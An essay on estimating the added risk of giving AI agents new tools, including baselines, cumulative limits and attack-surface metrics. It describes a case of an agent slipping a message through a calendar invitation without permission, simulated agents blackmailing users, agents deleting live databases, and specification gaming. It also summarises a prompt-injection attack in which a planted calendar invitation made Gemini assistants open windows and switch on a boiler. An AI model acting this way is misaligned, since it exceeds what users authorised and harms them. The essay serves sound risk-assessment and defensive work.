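# Judging the added risk of giving AI agents new powers to act

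## AI agents, their tools and what "added risk" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it calls in several steps to carry out a task. A language model on its own, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. If a user complains to it about a lost parcel, it can draft a letter for the user to send. An agent with access to the user's mail can look up the order, write to the shop, read the reply and claim the refund. People want agents for tasks like this, but each further ability they give an agent raises the question of how much danger it adds to a situation that was probably not safe to begin with.

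The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a Georgetown University workshop, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. It describes a system as more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of only advising, as a chatbot would. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system by its parts. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says that such a system consists of at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. This definition is easier to use for estimating risk because anyone can list an agent's tools.

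### How text becomes action

A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. The model acts only through the scaffolding, which gives it the user's request and a description of the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and input values as text. The scaffolding turns that text into a call, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call or its final answer. An agent may go through this loop twice or several hundred times in one task.

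Some tools act through an actuator, which is anything that turns a command into a change in the world. Engineers usually use the word for a motor or a valve, but here it also covers a lock, a payment and a database write, because an agent can cause harm without controlling a robot. Toner and colleagues give the example of a bot that manages a shop's inventory entirely over the internet but can still hire people through online platforms and have goods delivered to an address.

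A tool's permissions determine what an agent can do with it. One calendar tool might only let an agent read events, while another might also let it create and delete them. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, based on a workshop with about 140 experts, classifies access by both permission level (read-only, constrained write or full write) and whether the agent works in a trusted or untrusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent that operates a whole computer both have full write access, but the coding agent sees only vetted material, while the other is also exposed to content from the open internet.

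Labeling a tool read-only does not restrict what it can do, as a permission would. Most public tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard under which a program called a server offers one or more tools. A server can label a tool read-only or destructive, but the protocol's maintainers call these labels hints and warn that a server can falsely label a tool read-only when it deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A guarantee has to come from something the server does not control, such as a sandbox or a network block.

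An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. A new power is a tool or permission that lets the agent change something it could not change before. Judging whether a power is new takes care. In its reply to NIST's notice, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, described an agent that had no access to email but found it could pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Whoever gave the agent write access to the calendar also gave it a way to send messages, probably without noticing.

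### What tools agents have

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a census of MCP tools, was the largest public attempt to chart how these powers are spreading when it appeared. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, divided tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent. He also separated narrow-purpose tools, which work in one constrained environment, from general-purpose tools, which give access to an unconstrained one such as the web or a whole desktop.

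| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Reason through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

General-purpose tools for taking action widen an agent's action space the most. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious worst case, whereas an agent with a tool for clicking a mouse can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen, including sending cryptocurrency.

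Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Verification left 19,388 servers holding 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools, and 14 human validators, each labelling 100 tools, agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, and from 21% to 71% among tools released by registered companies. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools on offer, so people installed them disproportionately often. Tools for controlling browsers and computers drove most of the rise. Servers able to execute payments were still few, but their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

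Stein could not observe agents calling tools, so he estimated use from downloads. He could match downloads to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and he assumed that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a server just to try it therefore counts the same as a firm that uses it in daily work. Downloads also miss tools that run on someone else's machine and need no installation, and this gap has probably grown. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), servers available only in hosted form rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026, overtaking those that users install locally. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws on a newer and larger collection than Stein's census, with 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17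 marketplaces. The two collections were gathered differently, however, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines observed use, through a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. These figures come from a single provider, and its own model, Claude, classified the calls. They still suggest that download numbers alone can overstate the risk, since an action tool that edits a file on request, with a backup and a person watching, poses little danger. However, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. The direction of Stein's trend towards action looks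 credible to me, but the trend seems a weak guide to how often agents do anything consequential.

### Hijacking, mistakes and aims nobody gave

A power can lead to harm if an outsider hijacks the agent, or if the agent makes a mistake or pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

Hijacking usually works by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because, in the loop described above, the user's request, emails and web pages all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. An attacker only has to place the instructions where the agent will later read them, without breaking into the user's account or talking to the agent, and the user may never see them.

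*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an email or calendar invitation can be enough to make an AI agent misuse its powers. The paper targeted assistants built on Gemini, Google's language model, which could read mail and calendars and control devices in the home. The attacker sends the victim an email or invitation containing instructions for the assistant. When the victim later asks an ordinary question, such as what is on this week, the assistant fetches the invitation, reads the planted text into its working context, and acts on it using permissions the victim granted for other purposes. Working on their own accounts, the researchers used this method to open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. Google responded with several defences, including extra user confirmations for sensitive actions and classifiers that look for injected prompts.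 The result is therefore evidence that this kind of attack is possible, but it gives little indication of how often it would succeed today.

Stein points out that an agent's tools affect such an attack in two ways. Tools that read the open web or incoming mail make the agent more likely to encounter planted instructions, and it can carry them out only if it also has tools to act. A reading tool that looks harmless may therefore expose the agent to an attack.

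An agent can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker and without exceeding its permissions. Anthropic imagines a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either. Stein cites worse cases that actually happened, in which agents in production use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

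The remaining route, misalignment, is the hardest to define. Among the risks from uncompromised models, NIST's notice lists "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author did not intend, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives more generally. Stein gives the example of agents that blackmailed their users in simulations. Misalignment can be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. The agent that smuggled a message into a calendar invitation was pursuing its user's stated goal in a way the user had not authorised, which could count as either. The distinction still matters because a misaligned tendency sits in the underlying model, and many agents run on the same few models. A mistake may ruin one person's inbox, while a bad update to a popular model could affect every agent built on it at once. Whether the tendency does any damage then depends, as Stein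 says, on the tools each agent has.

### Marginal risk

All this describes how dangerous an agent is, which is a different quantity from how much danger one more power adds. The second quantity is the marginal risk:

ΔR = R(agent with the power) − R(baseline)

The baseline is the situation with which one compares the agent that holds the new power, and choosing it is a problem in its own right. R is expected harm over some fixed period, say a year. To get it, list the ways things can go wrong, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the results:

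R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The list must not include the same event twice, and the severities need a common unit. Money is the usual choice, though it is awkward for injuries or lost privacy.

For any single way of going wrong, write p and s for its probability and severity in the baseline, and p′ and s′ for the same quantities once the agent has the power. Its contribution to ΔR is p′s′ − ps, which can be rearranged as

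(p′ − p) × s + p′ × (s′ − s).

The left-hand term is harm that becomes more frequent, and the right-hand term is harm that becomes worse when it happens. The second is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant that can only read mail has a 1% chance per year of being hijacked, and that a hijack costs its owner $300 in confusion and bad advice. The owner now lets it pay bills. Hijacks are no more common, but each one costs $5,000, which adds 0.01 × $4,700, or $47 a year, to the expected loss. The assistant can now also pay the wrong company, and a 5% chance per year of losing $200 that way adds another $10.

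ΔR can also be negative. Suppose the same owner used to have an 80% chance each year of forgetting a bill and paying a $100 late fee, and the assistant prevents this. The power then removes $80 of expected harm and adds $57, leaving the household $23 better off on average. An owner who could not survive losing $5,000 may still reasonably decline to give the assistant that power.

### The assistant and the front door

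In a hypothetical household, an assistant reads its owner's mail and calendar and answers questions about them. It cannot send mail or change the calendar. The owner controls the front door's smart lock from a phone. The house has the usual weak points, such as a back window that a determined person could force and a spare key with a neighbour. The owner is thinking of letting the assistant control the lock, so that it can let in the plumber at ten or a courier while everyone is out.

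The parts for such an assistant already exist. The Gemini assistants that Nassi and colleagues attacked combined mail, calendar and home controls in 2025. In *Google Home now works better with a wider range of smart locks*, Kerns (2026) reported in August that Google's smart-home platform could now control the bolt and latch of some locks separately. In *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*, Alexander (2026) announced a November update that included both keyless entry and faster Gemini performance.

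All three routes to harm are possible in this example. A burglar could send an email whose hidden text tells the assistant to open the door at 2 p.m. The assistant could misread a rescheduled appointment and unlock the house on the wrong day. Or, having learned to get deliveries completed, it could start leaving the door open whenever a parcel is due, without being asked.

Estimating ΔR for the lock takes several separate judgements. The baseline is what the owner would otherwise have, such as the same assistant without control of the lock. The attack surface shows who can now reach the bolt but could not before. Interaction effects matter because an assistant that knows when the house is empty and can also open it may be worse than the two abilities separately. The likelihood of misuse comes from tests of how often agents use a power they hold to cause harm, with or without an attacker.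 Attacker effort matters because a burglar may not bother to write a deceptive email if the back window is an easier way in. Severity depends on what happens once the door is open, and past break-ins and failures, in machinery and in software, give some idea of how much a new connection can change it. Multiplying and adding these parts gives an estimate of ΔR, with a range wide enough to reflect how poorly some of them are known.

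## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the new power and the risk in a baseline case, so the estimate can change with the baseline even if the agent stays the same. If an AI assistant is to be given control of a front door, the owner, a lock maker and an insurer could agree on every fact about the assistant and still disagree about whether the new power adds danger, because each uses a different baseline.

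### One lock, five baselines

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a burglary costs the household $5,000. The back window and the neighbour's spare key together create a 2% chance of a burglary each year, an expected loss of $100. An assistant that only reads mail adds $3, from a 1% chance of a $300 hijack. Giving it control of the lock adds another $40, from a 0.8% chance that a burglar walks in through the front door because of a planted email, a misread appointment or a habit of leaving the door open for parcels. The total expected loss is then $143 a year.

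| Baseline | What the household would have instead | Expected loss | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent without the power | The assistant only reads; the owner opens the door by phone | $103 | +$40 |
| A person doing the job | A neighbour's son lets visitors in, with a 0.6% chance of admitting a burglar | $133 | +$10 |
| The existing system with its known holes | The owner leaves a key under the doormat on delivery days, with a 1% chance that a burglar finds it | $153 | −$10 |
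| The world before modern AI | No assistant; the owner opens the door by phone | $100 | +$43 |
| A competitor's product | A rival assistant opens the door without asking the owner, with a 2% chance of admitting a burglar | $203 | −$60 |

Comparing the same agent with and without a new tool isolates the tool's effect. It is also the easiest comparison to run, since a tester can switch the tool off and repeat the same tasks. But the right baseline for deciding whether to grant the tool is whatever would actually happen if it were refused, and that may not be the same agent working without it. For example, if the agent can't unlock the door, an owner who is out all day and cannot answer the phone will leave a key under the mat.

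That principle needs care, because a bad enough status quo makes any alternative look good. The assistant's figure is −$10 only because it ends the use of the doormat, and the owner could end that today without giving the assistant anything. (The separate argument that a new way in hardly matters to a house that is already easy to enter depends on how much effort attackers will spend.) The comparison with a person has a different weakness. The neighbour's son's mistakes affect one house, but an email that fools one assistant may fool the same product in thousands of houses, and a household that calculates only its own risk leaves this out.

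Comparing against the pre-AI baseline counts all the risk the assistant has brought. Here that is only $3 a year more than the risk from the lock alone. If the owner had already handed over the garage door, at another $40 a year, the pre-AI comparison would show an increase of $83 (assuming the two risks simply add), while the same-agent comparison would still show $40. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It first estimates each scenario without language models, from historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system work differently because they have no baseline. Likewise, before the owner had an assistant, there was no risk of one unlocking the door because it had come to favour deliveries, so all of that risk counts as added and no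 historical rate helps to estimate it.

Comparing the assistant with a competitor's product helps a buyer choose between the two, but not decide whether to give either one control of the lock.

### Describing the baseline in six steps

Naming a baseline is quick, but describing it takes work. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for doing this. They wrote for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and for deliberate misuse only. The steps are:

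1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk to this situation.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing added risk and found six incomplete. The six might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

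Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk in two cases. They considered it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They considered it substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person with far less skill than older image editing needed, and real victims had already suffered. The judgment on software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have since become much better at finding them. The paper stated the assumptions behind that judgment, chiefly that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and continue investing in them, so a revision can start by checking whether those assumptions still hold.

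Someone who misuses an open model runs it himself, but when a tool is misused, the victim is usually the person who controls the agent. The list of threats from a tool also has to include mistakes and misalignment. However, the description of existing risk can cover one house or one firm instead of the whole of society.

An assessor who counts an existing defence in the baseline cannot assume that it will work against a route created by the agent's new power. For example, a burglar alarm that sounds when someone forces the back window may not sound when the front door opens on a valid command.

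Evidence is easier to get for a tool than for an open model. Kapoor and colleagues had to ask what an open model offers beyond a web search, which is hard to measure across a whole society. With a tool, a tester can give the same agent the same tasks and the same planted emails, with and without the lock connected. Responding to problems is also easier. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but an owner can withdraw the assistant's permission in seconds, limit it to certain hours, or require a tap on the phone before the bolt moves. Withdrawing permission won't undo a theft that has already happened, though.

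The estimate from the last step can become outdated even if the tool stays the same, because its maker may replace the model behind it or the owner may connect other tools to the same agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to re-test the affected parts whenever tool use or agent capabilities change materially, instead of relying on earlier assessments. For the lock, this means recording the model version and the other tools in use, and treating the estimate as void once either changes.

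Even a complete set of answers is not enough to make a decision. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of. A benefit such as the plumber getting in at ten has to be considered separately.

### Baselines that move

AI companies face the same choice when they decide how strongly to protect a new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that companies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. The gap between the two grows over time because every release raises the post-AI baseline for the next. Each model can then look safe compared with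 its predecessors even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Some companies also measure themselves against their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

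Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the condition so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It committed to pressing the US government for regulation if it did so. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the rival's position rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These details are as of 2025, and companies revise such policies often.

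The reasoning behind such clauses is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, guarding a second, equally capable one may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues show that this assumes the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because more people are harmed when more people use poorly protected models. A company also seldom knows enough about a rival's safeguards to be sure that they are weaker than its own.

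For tools that act in a particular place, the argument seems to fail almost completely. Someone seeking help with a weapon can choose among models, but a burglar cannot choose which assistant runs a house's lock. Suppose one maker's assistant opens doors without asking the owner, and a second maker drops its confirmation step to match. Every door belonging to the second maker's customers is now easier to open, and the first maker's lack of a confirmation step does not offset that added risk.

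Williams and colleagues describe two ways that comparison with rivals could lower standards. In a race to the bottom, one careless company reduces its protection and the others quickly follow to stay competitive. In the "boiling frog" version, each company accepts an increase in risk that is small by any reasonable measure, but nobody notices the total because nobody is responsible for adding it up. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns of "risk creep" under moving baselines. It adds that a fixed historical baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it does not recommend one type of baseline over the other.

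European transport regulation, especially for railways, has an older rule whose baseline can also move, but only towards safety. The rule, called GAMAB (from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" allows trade-offs, so a new train control system could be worse in one respect if it made up for this in another. But if regulators apply the rule accurately, each new system is at least as safe overall as the one before, and a competitor's poor record doesn't lower the standard for anyone.

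GAMAB is a strict test for a new power, because the power passes only if it removes at least as much risk as it adds. With the figures above, the assistant passes when compared with the key under the doormat ($143 versus $153) but fails when compared with the owner's phone ($143 versus $103). The phone better fits "state of the art", since any household with a smart lock can already use it.

### Comparing without a right answer

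All of these comparisons work only if someone can recognise a failure. People can usually tell when a lock has failed, if only afterwards. Much of the work people give agents, such as ranking job applicants or scoring bids for a contract, is harder to check. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists four reasons why the right answer may be missing. It may be impossible to know, as with what a defendant held in custody would have done if released. It may arrive years too late, it may take too much expert time to produce, or an organisation may prefer not to collect it.

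Their method compares the behaviour of the old and new systems without scoring either against the truth. It treats risk as a list of separate scores, for security, fairness, cost and so on, instead of a single sum of money. Evaluators can compare the systems in three ways:

- **Predictability.** They give a system the same input repeatedly, or reword it, and measure how much the output changes.
- **Capability.** They measure performance on benchmarks, agreement with human reviewers, and speed.
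- **Interaction dominance.** They set the systems against each other in simple scored games, for example to see which one changes the other's stated beliefs.

One system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluators must call the two incomparable and specify which further tests could show whether one is better. This rule avoids false precision, but it may leave an owner without a clear answer when a decision is due.

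Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation where two people score every application and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. They replaced one of the two with an AI reviewer. The AI was self-consistent, as the human reviewers were, but it generally agreed with a human less than two humans agreed with each other. It also opened the process to prompt injection and data leaks. This last finding is hard to reconcile with one of the study's starting assumptions, that the AI brings no qualitatively new risks that overwhelm existing safeguards. Whether that assumption holds is the main point in dispute when an agent is given a new power.

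*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds the same comparison into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Its example is a pilot system for evaluating government tenders, in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8% of the time. The marginal risk was therefore −0.2 percentage points, and the 2.8% rate was also below the preset limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that an agency can safely adopt the system.

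That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. On 200 tenders, 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender, so the result shows no sign of harm but can hardly show an improvement. The 5% limit applied to the rate of inconsistency rather than its increase over the human pairs, which makes it a loose test of marginal risk. Most importantly, the AI and the human reviewer can agree on a score that is wrong. If a bidder hid instructions in a tender document, the AI might give the bid a high score, and the two scores would still count as consistent if the human reviewer also liked the bid.

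The method is still useful for the front door, because burglaries are too rare for the owner to learn from them in time. The owner could give the assistant a hundred requests ("the courier is here early, let her in"), reword each one, and count how often the decision changes. If the decision to open the door depends on phrasing, the owner has reason to worry even if no burglar has exploited it yet.

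Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that claims of the form "no worse than the baseline" often leave out whether anyone had established that the baseline was safe. They also describe "actuation-limited" claims, which rest on a system's inability to send commands to equipment. Giving the agent an actuator makes such a claim false, so the safety case then needs a different argument.

### Many small steps

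Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard for dangerous technology, whatever the baseline. Their objection is partly moral. If a laboratory runs a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic, the arrival of an equally careless laboratory does not excuse the first. In a legal example from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends his career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The critics also argue that companies that compare themselves with one another have less reason to agree on a common limit that would make everyone safer.

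Their most damaging objection is that someone who has to keep the added risk of each step small can reach the same place by taking smaller steps. An owner who would never give an assistant control of the whole house at once might grant it the lock in March, the alarm in May and the garage in June, each time comparing the assistant only with how it was before that change.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each new power carries a 1% chance per year of a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident from ten such powers is

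1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

An owner who refuses anything that adds more than 2% risk would reject the ten powers as a package but accept them one at a time, because each adds only 1%. Splitting the powers into smaller grants barely changes the total, since a hundred grants of 0.1% each add up to 9.5%. The same arithmetic applies when ten companies each add 1% to a risk the public bears.

Independence is an optimistic assumption if one planted email could trigger all ten powers. In the extreme case, the chance of any incident stays at 1%, but an incident would involve everything the assistant controls.

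This objection succeeds against a baseline that moves after every grant. It does not defeat comparison as such. Write R₀ for the risk on the day the assistant could only read, and R₁, R₂ and so on for the risk after each new power. Then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

The increases in risk from the small steps add up exactly to the total rise above the fixed baseline if the assessor measures each one with all the earlier powers in place. An owner can therefore limit the running total, and splitting a grant into smaller steps will not get around that limit. With a limit of 5%, five grants of 1% pass, bringing the total to 4.9%, and the sixth fails because it would raise the total to 5.9%. If the grants are 0.1% each, the fifty-second is the first to fail.

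The running total also keeps the main practical advantage of marginal risk, which is that people can often measure it when they cannot measure anything else. Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to quantify because such events are rare, depend on context and leave little data. Subtracting the risk of one situation from that of another cancels out whatever risk they share. One can estimate what the lock adds without knowing the true risk of the back window, so long as the lock does not change how burglars use the window. However, errors accumulate in the total. If each of ten estimates is half a percentage point too low, the total is five points too low, so it makes sense to occasionally compare the agent with all its powers directly with the agent that has none.

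Writing down a baseline can also expose risks that already exist, a benefit critics tend to overlook. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations usually accept existing systems because nothing has gone badly wrong, and rarely measure their risks. The household in the example had never estimated the risk from the key under the doormat. At $50 a year, that risk is greater than the lock's, and the owner can remove the key whatever happens with the assistant.

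Proposals for AI companies similarly combine comparison with a ceiling on risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing increases in risk with suitable base cases and setting thresholds for intolerable harm, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities should change the threshold for release. Alaga and Chen want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

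A cumulative limit works best when someone can track the total risk and enforce the limit. In a household, the owner can refuse to give the assistant a sixth power. Ten competing companies have nobody in that position unless a regulator or a binding agreement creates one, and until then the small-steps objection still applies to them. No limit can settle the moral complaint when the risk falls on other people. An owner may accept the risk of letting an assistant open her own front door, but if it also opens the shared entrance of an apartment building, it endangers neighbours who never agreed to that risk.

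For her own house, she could fix the baseline at $103, the figure for the assistant that only reads, and allow a total rise of $60 a year. The lock adds $40. The garage would add another $40 and bring the rise to $80, over the limit, even though it is no more dangerous than the lock. She would have to leave the garage out or make the lock safer first, perhaps by having the assistant ask her before it opens the door.

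## Measuring the attack surface before and after

A system's attack surface is the set of parts an attacker can use to get in, get data out or cause damage. For the baseline assistant, which only reads, these are mainly the mail and calendar that strangers can write to. Connecting the lock adds the bolt and the link that carries commands to it.

Software engineers have measured attack surfaces for more than twenty years, mostly to find out whether a new version of a program exposes more than the old one. Giving an agent a new power raises a similar question, so their methods are a natural starting point. However, *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, notes that security professionals have different conceptions of what the term means. Readers can therefore learn little from an attack surface score until they know what its author counted.

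### Counting the ways into Windows

Michael Howard of Microsoft identified 17 "attack vectors", features of Windows that gave attackers likely opportunities, such as open network connections, enabled guest accounts and files that anybody could change. He gave each vector a weight and added up the weights of every instance on a running machine to get its Relative Attack Surface Quotient. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more vectors and explained why it counted opportunities for attack instead of known bugs or security bulletins. Counting known bugs misses the bugs nobody has found, and counting bulletins ignores how a particular machine is set up.

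Under Howard's weights, an open network socket scores 1.0. An installed service (a program that runs in the background) scores 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service with both features adds 2.1, slightly more than two open sockets.

The measure gave plausible results when administrators locked a machine down. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after they applied the official security checklist. Windows 2000's score fell from 342.2 to 305.1. Code Red, a worm that spread through the web server, also did not affect the locked-down configurations. The owner needs the same kind of before-and-after measurement, but for adding powers instead of removing them.

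Howard and colleagues warned against reading much into the total. It adds together different kinds of things, such as sockets and user accounts, so two machines with quite different weaknesses can get the same score. They preferred to compare one class at a time ("fewer services running by default") and only between versions of the same system. They thought it would be a big mistake to score Windows against Linux, because the relevant features and likely threats differ. They also noted that a machine may score well only because its features are switched off, and that it loses this advantage as its owner switches them on. Agents have the same problem, since people tend to connect tools one at a time after the first review.

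### Damage divided by effort

Howard's list depended on his knowledge of Windows. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University tried the same approach on four versions of Linux and could find no systematic way to set the weights, so they counted every vector equally. They then looked for a method that didn't need an expert's list. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) describes it in three steps.

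1. **Find the resources an attacker could use.** These are of three kinds. Methods are the functions in the program's code that take in data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points). Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach the program. Untrusted data items are things like files that both the program and an attacker can read or write.
2. **Score each resource by its damage-effort ratio.** Damage is the harm an attacker could do with the resource, and effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use it.
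3. **Add up the ratios within each kind.** The result is three totals, one each for methods, channels and data:

⟨ Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data ⟩

A method's damage value depends on the privilege its code runs with. On a Unix machine, the "root" account can do anything, so Manadhata and colleagues gave root privilege a damage value of 5 and an ordinary logged-in user's privilege a 3. They set effort at 1 for a method that anyone can call and 3 for one that requires a login. A method that runs as root and needs no login thus scores 5/1 = 5. Requiring a login reduces its score to 5/3, or about 1.7.

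They used the method to compare two FTP servers, which let people transfer files, and two IMAP servers, which let mail programs fetch mail.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD (files) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (files) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

No server in either pair is better on all three totals, and the measurement does not combine them into one score. An administrator who mainly fears a takeover of the machine should compare the method totals and choose ProFTPD, while one who worries about the stored files should compare the data totals and choose Wu-FTPD. The published method totals for ProFTPD and Courier do not match the published counts and weights, which give 322.00 and 473.67, but the rankings are the same either way.

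All four measurements are probably too low. A function can receive outside data indirectly, when another function passes it along, and the team had no software to trace this automatically. They found some indirect entry points in the mail servers and did not look for any in the FTP servers.

### More potential attacks

A companion paper supplies a proof. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, describe a program as a machine that moves between states by taking in data, sending it out or working internally. Suppose system A has every entry and exit point, channel and untrusted data item that system B has, and at least one more. Then, everything else being equal,

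attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B),

which means that every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks.

Giving an agent a new tool fits this description well. The agent keeps everything it had and gains something, so its attack surface grows regardless of the weights chosen. But the definition of a potential attack covers any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or sends out data, including a customer logging in and downloading her own file. The theorem therefore shows only that a system with more ways in and out allows more sequences of events, not how many of the added sequences would do harm or whether anyone would try them.

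The proof also can't be used to rank the two FTP servers, because neither server has all of the other's resources. Comparing them therefore depends entirely on the weights. A second theorem covers differences in weights, but only between systems that have the same resources, where some of those resources are more damaging or easier to reach in one system than in the other. The system with the larger measurement then has the same number of potential attacks or more.

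Whether a larger attack surface leads to more break-ins is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed in quality. Some of it is informed opinion. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues surveyed twenty experienced system administrators, and 70% agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, while 20% disagreed. The team also analysed 110 Microsoft security bulletins, which yielded 202 observations. Flaws in code with higher privileges tended to have higher severity ratings, and flaws that required more access rights tended to have lower ones. These ratings are not fully independent evidence for the ratio, because Microsoft bases them on a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are nearly the same as damage and effort. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked the server rankings against real attacks.

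Later work gave the measurement some support. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, reported that most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox reduced the measurement, as they should if it tracks risk. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) instead used crash records to identify the attack surface of Windows 8. This method selected 48.4% of the system's program files, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Flaws do seem to concentrate in exposed code, but inspecting nearly half of the system's files would still be a lot of work.

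I find one anecdote, about the Sasser worm, more persuasive than the statistics. The worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could call in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators. Microsoft did not need to know about the worm in advance for this restriction to protect against it.

### Objections to the numbers

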